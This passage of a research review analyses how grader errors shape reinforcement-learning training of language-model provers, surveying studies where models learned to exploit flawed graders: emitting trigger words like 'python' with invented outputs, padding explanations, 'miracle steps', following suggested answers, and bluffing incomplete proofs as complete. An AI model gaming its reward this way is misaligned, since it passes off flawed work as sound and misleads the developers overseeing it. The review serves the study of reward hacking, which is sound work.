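As long as J stays positive, random errors change how fast the prover learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues summarise learning speed as proportional to J, so a prover trained with a grader at J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as one trained with a perfect grader. This is only a rough guide because grading errors also affect σ. In large groups, S trains the prover at about 65% of a perfect grader's speed at both q = 2% and q = 50%, close to its J of 0.595. L trains it at 85% of a perfect grader's speed at q = 50% but only 48% at q = 2%, where L's false acceptances inflate σ.

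Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming, where unit tests supplied the true verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems, using groups of eight attempts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They flipped verdicts at random to set the error rates. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

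| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the equation predicts, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is far faster than the equation implies. At J = 0.3, three times as far from zero, the gain was only 1.8 to 3.2 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero. Some of those answers would have been correct if completed, so cutting them off would have lowered J further.

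In the two runs with J = 0.3, which are the most relevant to strictness, false rejections did less harm than false acceptances. One reason follows from the gap formula. If every problem had a success rate of 12.8%, the gap in groups of eight would be about 0.75 with only false rejections and 0.60 with only false acceptances. When most attempts are flawed, false acceptances occur far more often than false rejections and add more variance. The formula is symmetrical, so the two gaps would swap at a success rate of 87.2%. False acceptances therefore do more harm on problems the prover usually fails, and false rejections on those it usually solves.

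The theory gives a similar result for the end of training. With no false rejections, the flawed share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but any false rejections slow this to 1/t. Rad and colleagues cite the J = 0.3 results as support for these rates. However, the rates imply faster late improvement for the run with no false rejections, and that run did worse. Both runs had accuracies below 21%, so neither was near that late stage.

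The algebra applies to any accept-or-reject reward, including one for proofs, but the accuracies come from one small model and one programming task. The equation also describes one problem at a time, so a grader with a positive J on average could have a negative J on some hard problems, and training would then make the prover worse at those.

### Which kinds of proof grow

GRPO acts on every distinction between attempts, and validity is only one of them. Proofs can also be grouped by technique, length or opening sentence. A type of proof that the grader accepts with probability α has an expected advantage of (α − a)/σ. If an update multiplies each attempt's probability by 1 + ε × advantage, where ε is a small number, a type with share π ends up with a share of

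π × (1 + ε(α − a)/σ)

A type of proof therefore becomes more common when its acceptance rate is above the average for the problem, and less common when it is below. This rule is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Under random errors, every flawed type has an acceptance rate of FPR, which is below the average whenever J is positive, so all flawed types become less common. A systematic error can raise one flawed type's acceptance rate above the average, and that type then becomes more common even though J is positive.

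Soubki, Tan and Cranmer derive a more general version in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The change in the average level of a trait equals the covariance between that trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each answer's probability. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, and it is exact for any trait that can be determined from the question and answer.

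In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer attributed to another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, from 10% to 90% of the time. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched this change. The reward contained no errors, but agreeing with the suggestion was correlated with being right, so training strengthened the habit of agreeing. A prover can similarly pick up habits from whatever accepted proofs have in common.

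*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to forecasting. In its model, each batch changes a behaviour's log-weight in proportion to the behaviour's share of attempts times its mean advantage. Forecasts that used both a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage were more accurate than forecasts that used frequency alone.

The share appears in that formula because a behaviour can be reinforced only in the attempts where it occurs. A rare type is therefore reinforced less than a common one with the same acceptance rate, which creates an exception to the growth rule. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, suppose that 90% of valid proofs use one method and 10% use another, while all flawed proofs are of one type. The rarer method's share grows when half of all attempts are flawed. When only a tenth are flawed, it loses share to the common method, even though its acceptance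 rate is still above average. This happens with a perfect grader too.

### How much random error training tolerates

Several experiments have added known errors to rewards that a program could compute correctly. Egashira and colleagues trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and randomly flipped 20% or 50% of one kind of verdict. The errors slowed training, but final accuracy was generally similar. Gupta and Joshi read the results slightly less favourably, noting that OLMo3-7B ended with lower accuracy when the grader rejected half of its correct answers.

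*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) studied short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the fraction of tests passed, and the main experiments inverted every test result in a group of 16 attempts with probability p. The table shows the average reward of Qwen3 8B on 90 validation problems near the end of training, scored with the true tests. The intervals reflect variation between training runs.

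| Groups inverted | Average reward | Change from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so inverting a fraction p of groups multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2p. At p = 30%, 40% of the signal remains, which was enough for nearly normal results. At p = 50%, the only remaining signal is the penalty for failing to produce a code block, which the experiment never inverted.

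Inverting the results of a whole group is an unusually mild error, for two reasons. First, it leaves the group's standard deviation unchanged, whereas errors on separate attempts add variance. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of 10% of individual attempts, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups and 0.884 for clean training. GLM4 9B finished at 0.835, compared with 0.895 and 0.884. Each result for individual attempts comes from only one or two runs, but a proof grader that reads each attempt separately is more likely to make this kind of error. Second, the experiment drew fresh errors each time a problem came up, and the training set was so small that each problem came up more than 30 times, whereas a real grader is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

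A smaller test on multiple-choice science questions gave similar results. Qwen3 8B improved from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards, to 0.604 with 5% of groups inverted, and to 0.603 with 30% inverted. Each setting was run once.

### Why the asymmetric sweep cannot settle the question

Plesner and colleagues also tested 25 combinations of false acceptance and false rejection rates, which looks like a direct test of whether to prefer a strict or a lenient grader. The table compares the best validation rewards for some pairs of settings in which the two rates are swapped.

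| The two error rates | Higher rate is false rejections | Higher rate is false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| 5% and 50% | 0.896 | 0.878 |
| 15% and 50% | 0.860 | 0.886 |
| 30% and 40% | 0.895 | 0.875 |
| 30% and 50% | 0.888 | 0.864 |

Across all ten such pairs, the setting with more false rejections did better in six and worse in three, with one tie. Plesner and colleagues state that the experiment cannot establish a preference for precision, although Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advice to developers to prioritise it.

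The problem is that the errors again apply to whole groups. One random draw decides whether every passed test in the group becomes a failure, and another decides whether every failed test becomes a pass. If only one of these happens, all 16 attempts receive the same reward and every advantage is zero. If both happen, every advantage changes sign. If neither happens, the advantages are correct. With a false rejection rate of x and a false acceptance rate of y, the probabilities are:

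- correct advantages: (1 − x)(1 − y)
- reversed advantages: xy
- zero advantages: x + y − 2xy

Exchanging x and y leaves all three probabilities the same, and the penalty for missing code barely affects this symmetry. Any differences between exchanged settings must therefore come almost entirely from chance, and each setting had essentially one run. A fair test would draw errors separately for each attempt, as Rad and colleagues did.

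Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Reward peaked at 0.871 in training with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at only 0.704 and then declined. Both judges correctly identified over 90% of the tests that passed, but the smaller one had lower precision. But precision also depends on how good the trained model's programs are, so this comparison cannot show that low precision caused the failure.

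### A small test on arithmetic word problems

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training ran for 80 steps with groups of eight attempts. Correct rewards raised test accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. When Hou flipped 10% of the verdicts, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, with gains equal to 91% and 106% of the gain from correct rewards. Flipping 30% preserved 61% and 83% of the gain, measured at step 60 on a different set of problems.

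Hou attributes this robustness to GRPO's normalisation. Flipping a share ε of verdicts changes the expected reward of an answer from r to (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group mean removes the added ε, and Hou argues that dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 − 2ε. The division does this for expected rewards, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the actual rewards, which includes the variance that the flips add. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the gap formula predicts 72% of the learning speed without flips at the starting accuracy and 80% at the final accuracy.

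The results were better than this, perhaps because 80 steps was long enough for a somewhat slower run to catch up. Hou chose that length because accuracy had nearly levelled off by then in one of two longer runs. The comparison also relies on a single run with correct rewards, so its exact percentages are uncertain.

Hou used a fixed hash of each answer's text to decide whether to flip its verdict, so identical answers always received the same verdict. The errors were repeatable but followed no pattern that the model could learn, and they behaved like random noise. A proof grader that always misses a certain flaw may likewise do limited harm if the prover cannot learn which flaws it misses.

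Hou also tested a reward that checked only the answer's format, which preserved 16% and 30% of the gain. Before training, this reward accepted all correct answers and about 93% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.07. Its errors depended on format, which the model could learn. The model soon used the required format 97% of the time, so right and wrong answers received almost the same reward.

The same random errors did much more damage when Hou used the grader to select one answer from 32 attempts by the untrained model. With 10% of verdicts flipped, selection kept 57% of its possible gain, and with 30% flipped it kept 14%. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, but a selected answer depends on only a few, so a grader's success at picking the best proof is an imperfect guide to its value as a reward.

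### When a delay becomes a loss

The prediction that random errors only delay learning assumes that J stays positive, that training can continue as long as needed, and that nothing holds the prover near its starting point. Real runs often break the last two assumptions.

When the training budget is fixed, slower learning means lower final performance. Suppose that a prover starts with a success rate of 10% on a problem and training stops when a perfect grader would have raised it to 50%. Solving Rad and colleagues' equation for large groups gives a success rate of 38% with L and 33% with S. To reach 50%, L would need about 22% more steps and S about 41% more. Training for those extra steps would recover the loss. In the code experiment, accuracy was still rising in every run with a positive J when training stopped, so the results cannot confirm that noisy and clean runs would eventually reach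 the same accuracy.

A KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty makes the loss permanent. This is the penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the prover's own starting version. Training then settles where the pull of the reward equals the pull of the penalty. In the simplest form of the result that Rad and colleagues derive, the final success rate q* satisfies

log-odds(q*) − log-odds(q_ref) = (η/β) × (J/σ) × q*(1 − q*)

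where log-odds(q) is ln(q/(1 − q)), q_ref is the reference model's success rate, β is the strength of the penalty, and σ takes its value at q*. Errors that shrink J/σ weaken the pull of the reward and leave the prover closer to the reference. If q_ref is 10% and η/β is 10, the prover settles at 83% with a perfect grader, 76% with L and 65% with S. More training would not raise any of these figures. To reach 83% with S, the developer would have to cut β by about 55%, which would also let the prover drift further in other respects.

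Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no cap on how far an update could move a token's probability. Without a gradient correction, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the cap in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the training method caused some of the loss.

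The effect of reward errors also depends on the model being trained. In work by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. J was still 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicted only slower learning. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that a particular model will learn.

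## How lenient grading reinforces flawed proofs

If grading errors are random, training makes every kind of flawed proof rarer as long as J is positive, but real graders accept some kinds far more readily than others. The false acceptance rate is an average over all flawed proofs, so a grader with a rate of 1% can still accept one rare kind almost every time. Training can make that kind more common, which raises the average even though the grader has not changed.

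### A grader with a 1% false acceptance rate

Suppose 2% of attempts at a problem are valid and the grader accepts 60% of them, as S does. Another 1% use a particular flawed argument, which the grader accepts 95% of the time. The remaining 97% of attempts are also invalid, and the grader rejects them all. Its false acceptance rate is 0.0095/0.98, or about 1%, and its J is 0.59, almost the same as S's.

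The overall acceptance rate is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 2.15%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.145. In a large group, the expected advantages are:

- valid proofs: (0.60 − 0.0215) ÷ 0.145 = +3.99
- the favoured argument: (0.95 − 0.0215) ÷ 0.145 = +6.40
- other flawed proofs: (0 − 0.0215) ÷ 0.145 = −0.15

Valid proofs and the favoured argument both become more common, but the favoured argument does so faster. The table shows the result of applying the growth rule repeatedly in small steps.

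| Stage | Valid proofs | Favoured argument | Other flawed proofs | False acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 0.59 |
| Favoured argument catches up | 6% | 6% | 88% | 6% | 0.54 |
| Valid proofs peak | 16% | 53% | 31% | 60% | 0 |
| Later | 12% | 82% | 6% | 88% | −0.28 |

Valid proofs stop gaining when J reaches zero, so J still determines the direction of learning. However, J depends on the mix of flawed proofs as well as on the grader, and training changes the mix. J's later fall below zero can't be predicted from its starting value of 0.59 alone. It can't be detected from the average reward either, which rises throughout training, from about 2% to 85% in the last row.

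The highest acceptance rate of any flawed argument the prover can produce determines the outcome. Once the other flawed proofs have nearly disappeared, the overall acceptance rate lies between 60% and 95%, so valid proofs are accepted less often than average and the favoured flawed argument more often.

False rejections make this worse. If the grader accepted 90% of valid proofs, as L does, and treated flawed ones as before, valid proofs would peak at 56% of attempts instead of 16%. A developer who makes a grader stricter without lowering its acceptance of the favoured argument therefore helps that argument spread. To prevent the takeover, the grader has to accept that argument less often than it accepts valid proofs.

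The equations of Rad and colleagues also account for the weaker reinforcement of rare behaviour. In these equations, valid proofs increase slightly faster at first because they are twice as common, but the favoured argument eventually takes over.

### Which flaw spreads first

Experiments with language-model graders show the same pattern, in which how often a type of response appears matters at the start and how often the grader accepts it matters later. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a grader that compared its answers with reference answers. Some graders accept worthless responses, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 families of patterns under study, so Lyu and colleagues first added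 the patterns at different frequencies in a short round of fine-tuning.

At least one pattern spread in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread was always the one with the highest product of initial frequency and acceptance rate, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those 12 runs. Four further runs tested a common pattern against a rarer one that the grader accepted more often. The common pattern spread first in all four, but the rarer one later replaced it in three.

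This happened only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, no pattern spread. An accepted response on a hard problem is often the only accepted one in its group, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem. Proof training concentrates on hard problems, so its groups will often contain only one accepted response too.

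### What such an argument looks like in a proof

A flawed proof is more likely to pass a grader if it has the structure and vocabulary of a good proof but omits the difficult part. It may call the key lemma well known instead of proving it, prove the easy case and declare the others similar, or carry out several correct but irrelevant calculations and then announce the result. A prover can reuse these shortcuts on many problems with little change. Kong et al. and Ma et al. found that the graders they tested missed faults of this kind.

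*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that combines several of these faults. The problem asks which pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers satisfy a given equation for all n. The model tries two pairs, which fail. It then states f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without deriving them, checks the equation only for n = 1, and concludes after a mistaken calculation that no other pair works. The pair is correct, so a grader that checks only the final answer gives full reward.

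Mang and colleagues use the term "miracle step" for a correct result that appears without explanation. They suspect the model often remembers the answer. When they asked for an answer with no working, the correct one was among the model's 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution. A model writing a proof doesn't need to remember the result if the question states it.

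They then trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, each with a different reward. The first reward checked only the final answer, so it accepted every miracle step that led to a correct one. The second came from a grader that scored the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a marking scheme for the problem. The table shows how many of each trained model's correct answers had unsound reasoning.

| Fault | Answer-only reward | Marking-scheme reward |
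|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless errors to longer, more detailed solutions. On AIME 2024, a contest with numerical answers, 26.7% of problems had at least one sound solution among 1,024 attempts with the answer-only reward, compared with 62.6% with the marking-scheme reward.

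Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores used to train the grader and judged the final solutions. However, a comparison with human labels found no bias towards the second model. The counts compare two trained models, so they show that the choice of reward matters, but they don't show whether answer-only training made miracle steps more common than they were before training.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

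Egashira and colleagues ran the most direct test of systematic errors, using the same decimal arithmetic task as in their test of random errors. A program can compute every correct answer, so they could add a precisely defined flaw to the grader and track true accuracy alongside the reward. Each training step used four attempts at each of 64 questions, and most runs lasted 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

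| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula delimiter | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

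Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Systematic false rejections, like random errors, mainly delayed learning. In the third row, the models first stopped using the formatting that the grader rejected and then learned normally. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen got around this grader by switching to Chinese, and OLMo did so by inserting repetitive English words that misled the language detector.

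Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the grader accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every attempt in a group then received the same reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy plateaued. Rewarding the word "Certainly" also led to a plateau, because the models put it in front of mostly correct working. When the grader rewarded "python", the models wrote code-like text followed by an invented output, and accuracy collapsed.

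To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature as the average advantage of the attempts that contain it, computed using the correct rewards. It is positive if those attempts are correct more often than the rest. They then trained about 60 models, each with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. The table gives four examples.

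| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A model trained without grading errors reaches about 0.9. Phrases that tend to accompany correct work led to plateaus whether they were common or fairly rare. Phrases that accompany wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common, but otherwise mostly disappeared before training could reinforce them. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

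By analogy, a prover that omits one lemma from otherwise sound proofs would plateau. It would keep its other skills but have no incentive to learn to prove the lemma. A prover that develops a habit of replacing the whole argument could lose skills it already has.

Average error rates did not predict these outcomes. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value, they halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but training went worse than when they accepted near misses on both sides, especially for OLMo. The models probably learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

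The effect of the trigger depended heavily on how often the grader accepted it. When the grader accepted "python" answers 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger and learned almost normally. Both results fit the growth rule, because the grader always accepted correct answers and so favored them over the trigger. A proof grader has less room for error if it rejects some valid proofs. Under S, which accepts 60% of valid proofs, a flawed argument accepted 80% of the time would have the advantage.

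At a 100% acceptance rate, the trigger and correct answers earn the same reward, so the growth rule predicts that neither gains on the other. It fails to predict the collapse because it leaves out how reinforcement on one question affects the others. The word "python" works on every question, so reinforcing it on one makes it more likely on all of them, whereas each correct answer needs its own calculation. A reusable shortcut in proofs would have the same advantage over a valid argument.

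The pattern held across repeated runs, two other variants of the training method and a model with 32 billion parameters. But it depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw in the grader did not harm it.

### Graders that respond to plausibility

The next experiment used a grader with no deliberately inserted flaw. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school-level word problems and judge its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers to the same question and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low.

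Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong. The inflation disappeared when Zhou replaced the judge with an exact answer check and kept everything else the same, so the judge was the cause.

The wrong answers also misled models that were not used in training. The table gives each judge's error rate on answers written before and after training.

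| Judge | False acceptance rate before | After | J before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Every judge started with a clearly positive J, and training removed most of it. Using the unanimous verdict of three judges as the reward did not help. That rule's false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which was not one of the three, also accepted more wrong answers.

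Stricter instructions changed how many answers the judges accepted more than how well they distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. In a separate test on programming problems, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones under strict instructions. Under lenient instructions, it accepted 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones. The change in instructions moved the judge from one end of a poor ROC curve to the other, with a J of 0.10 under strict instructions and 0.05 under lenient ones.

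Zhou then let judges choose from 16 programs per problem and compared the judges' pass rate for the chosen programs with the true pass rate. The Llama judge's pass rate was 11 points too low under strict instructions and 72 points too high under lenient ones. The Gemma judge's was 52 points too high under strict instructions and 64 points too high under lenient ones. Instructions that are strict enough for one model can therefore still lead another to pass many incorrect programs.

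For the word problems, telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject if uncertain lowered its false acceptance rate after training from 89% to 72%. Making it write down its own answer before comparing lowered the rate to 1.2%. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be checked for a match. It does not transfer directly to proofs, because two valid proofs of the same theorem may have almost no lines in common.

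Inflation was much smaller when the model was usually right. When the model could reason step by step and began with 84% accuracy, the judge's pass rate ended only 9 points above the model's actual accuracy. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' result on hard problems. Even at low accuracy, the takeover is not inevitable. It occurred in three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge.

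### Weak and strong judges with marking schemes

A grader with a marking scheme can still give credit for things that are missing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of a question's criteria that a judge marked as met. GPT-4o-mini served as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three more capable models judged the same answers but did not affect training.

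At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of criteria that all three reference models rejected, among those for which the model had just begun to receive credit. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

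Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones, two to four times the strong judge's rates of 4.8% and 5.5%. Over the course of training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

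The answers that wrongly received credit had flaws similar to gaps in proofs. In 33% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A proof grader makes this mistake if it gives credit for showing that a sequence is bounded and that some value must recur when the proof shows only that the sequence is bounded. In another 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made, and in 17% the answer made the claim but left out the required reason or qualification. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made more mistakes of each kind.

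A strong judge can't make up for a poor marking scheme. In medicine, a model was trained with the strong judge and its answers were then compared with the original model's. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions, but without the criteria the same judges preferred the original model's on 78%. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised false or irrelevant statements. Marking schemes for proofs also award points for intermediate results, so they need deductions for false claims.

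The reference models in this study can also be wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided that problem by using a task where a program can score both the reasons and the conclusion. A 4-billion-parameter model explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, and the program calculated exactly which features of the request determined the decision.

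A lenient grader checked that the cited features were sufficient and ignored irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three were enough. The grader's average score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Exact grading raised the true score to an average of 0.871. Relative to how often they preferred the worse of two explanations, graders that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored too low. Replications also found that scoring too high did more damage, but their margin of error was too wide to confirm how much more.

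### When false acceptances do not spread

A study of ordinary programming tests found far less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from the widely used MBPP collection. Half of the runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, which some wrong programs pass. The other half used about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis in advance.

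After 400 steps, models trained with the weaker tests had a training reward 8.37 points higher. On tasks outside the training set, they scored only 0.20 points lower (90% interval from 0.42 higher to 0.74 lower). The share of accepted programs that failed the larger tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no increase in this share, although for one of them the comparison would probably have missed a rise of four points.

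Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the weaker tests but failed the larger set, and judged about 48% of them to be wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger tests, so the updates from those groups reinforced only suspect code.

Two features of the errors help explain why they did little damage. First, correct programs and these wrong ones both passed every time, and the growth rule predicts that equal pass rates leave their relative frequency unchanged, which matches the flat share Zhang measured. Second, the wrong programs had little in common. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. A bug that passes the tests for one task doesn't help on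 the next, so the model had no reusable pattern like "python" to learn.

Proof grading may lack both of these protections. Graders reject many valid proofs, so they can accept a flawed argument they favour more often than valid ones. A phrase such as "the remaining cases are similar" also fits almost any problem. Zhang also limits the conclusion to small models, short tasks and the training lengths tested.

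### What separates the cases

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and concluded that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning. The model cannot generalize from errors tied to particular questions, so these either stay contained, as in Zhang's study, or gradually reduce accuracy. When the model can learn to trigger false acceptances, training plateaus or collapses.

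In several cases in their survey, a model found such a trigger without the researchers' help. In one, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied logic tasks in which a model should find a general rule, but the checker tests only its predictions for individual cases. According to Gupta and Joshi, one trained model listed the cases instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A proof that checks examples and then asserts the general statement has the same fault.

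One model may find a trigger that another cannot, so a grader that is safe with one prover can be unsafe with another. The evidence also covers a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Several central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge.

Only part of this chain of events has direct support for complete proofs. Kong and colleagues and Ma and colleagues showed that capable graders accept proofs with missing or false central steps. The experiments that tracked such errors through training used arithmetic, short answers, code, logic, medical and scientific questions, or explanations of access decisions. Mang and colleagues came closest, but their problems had final answers. Egashira and colleagues leave formal reasoning and rewards based on marking schemes to future work. The claim that a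 reusable, readily accepted flaw can take over training is therefore well supported, but none of these experiments trained a prover on full prose proofs while measuring how often each kind of gap occurred and passed.

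## When bluffing pays more than admitting a gap

A prover that cannot complete an argument can write down what it has shown and state which step is missing, or it can bluff by presenting the same work as a complete proof. Under an accept-or-reject reward, admitting the gap earns nothing, while a bluff has some chance of passing. A stricter grader lowers that chance, but strictness alone cannot make admitting the gap earn a higher expected reward than bluffing.

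### The choice between submitting and admitting

Suppose that, as far as the prover can tell, its argument is valid with probability c. By the same calculation as for the overall acceptance rate, the grader accepts this submission with probability FPR + Jc. An accepted proof earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If admitting a gap earns a, submitting pays more on average when

c > (a − FPR) ÷ J

Training makes higher-reward responses more common, so a prover that can distinguish its stronger arguments from its weaker ones should move towards this rule without having to calculate it.

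With a = 0.3, the prover should submit when c exceeds about 0.29 under grader L and about 0.50 under grader S. A perfect grader would put the threshold at 0.30. S's threshold is higher almost entirely because S rejects some valid proofs. If it accepted every valid proof and still only 0.5% of flawed ones, the threshold would be 0.30. S therefore discourages bluffing partly by lowering the expected reward for submitting sound proofs.

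The reward for admitting a gap, a, has to lie between the grader's false positive rate (FPR) and its true positive rate (TPR). If a is below FPR, the prover should submit every proof, and if a is above TPR, it should submit none. When a is 0.7, the prover should submit under L only if its proof has more than a 0.76 probability of being valid. Under S, the same reward makes admitting a gap the better choice even when the proof is certainly valid, so a developer who replaces L with S also has to lower a.

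When a = 0, submitting a proof never gives a lower reward than admitting a gap, however strict the grader is. Consider a problem for which the prover can write only flawed proofs. In a group of 16 such proofs, at least one passes 56% of the time under L and 8% of the time under S. In a group of 16 that mixes bluffs and admissions, a single accepted bluff has an advantage of +3.87 and each admission has −0.26. If no bluff passes, every advantage is zero. A stricter grader therefore reinforces bluffing less often but still never reinforces an admission.

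The threshold formula assumes that the grader accepts all flawed proofs at the same rate. If the prover favours a kind of bluff that passes more often, the reward a for admitting a gap must exceed that bluff's acceptance rate to deter it, while staying below the acceptance rate for valid proofs. No value of a meets both conditions for the grader in the previous section, which accepted one flawed argument 95% of the time and valid proofs 60% of the time.

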